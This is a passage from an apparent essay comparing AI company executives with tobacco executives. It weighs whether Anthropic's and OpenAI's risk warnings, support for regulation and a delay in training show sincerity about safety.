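The clearest difference between AI executives and tobacco executives is that AI executives admit their products could be dangerous, whereas cigarette makers denied for decades that theirs caused disease. According to a Reuters report cited by Basu, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

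Neither statement proves much by itself. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits. In the same document, Anthropic described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

Asking for regulation doesn't prove good faith either, because Philip Morris eventually supported FDA regulation on terms that suited it. Amodei's terms are less convenient for Anthropic, since they would let the government block its models and leave the company open to lawsuits. But they might hurt some competitors more, because developers without embedded evaluators would have to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have them.

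Amodei says Anthropic takes voluntary steps because good practices spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take an interest in it. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and often criticizes the developers, likes the idea but suspects that some applicants name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His larger objection is that by staying at the front to influence its rivals, Anthropic also makes them develop AI faster.

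The training delay is better evidence of sincerity than any statement, because Anthropic loses time to close competitors by waiting. No cigarette maker is known to have held back a profitable brand while trying to make it safer. But the delay was Anthropic's own decision, made nine months after it dropped its promise to stop when safety fell behind. No law required the company to wait until January, and none requires it to show that its security and alignment have improved before it starts training.
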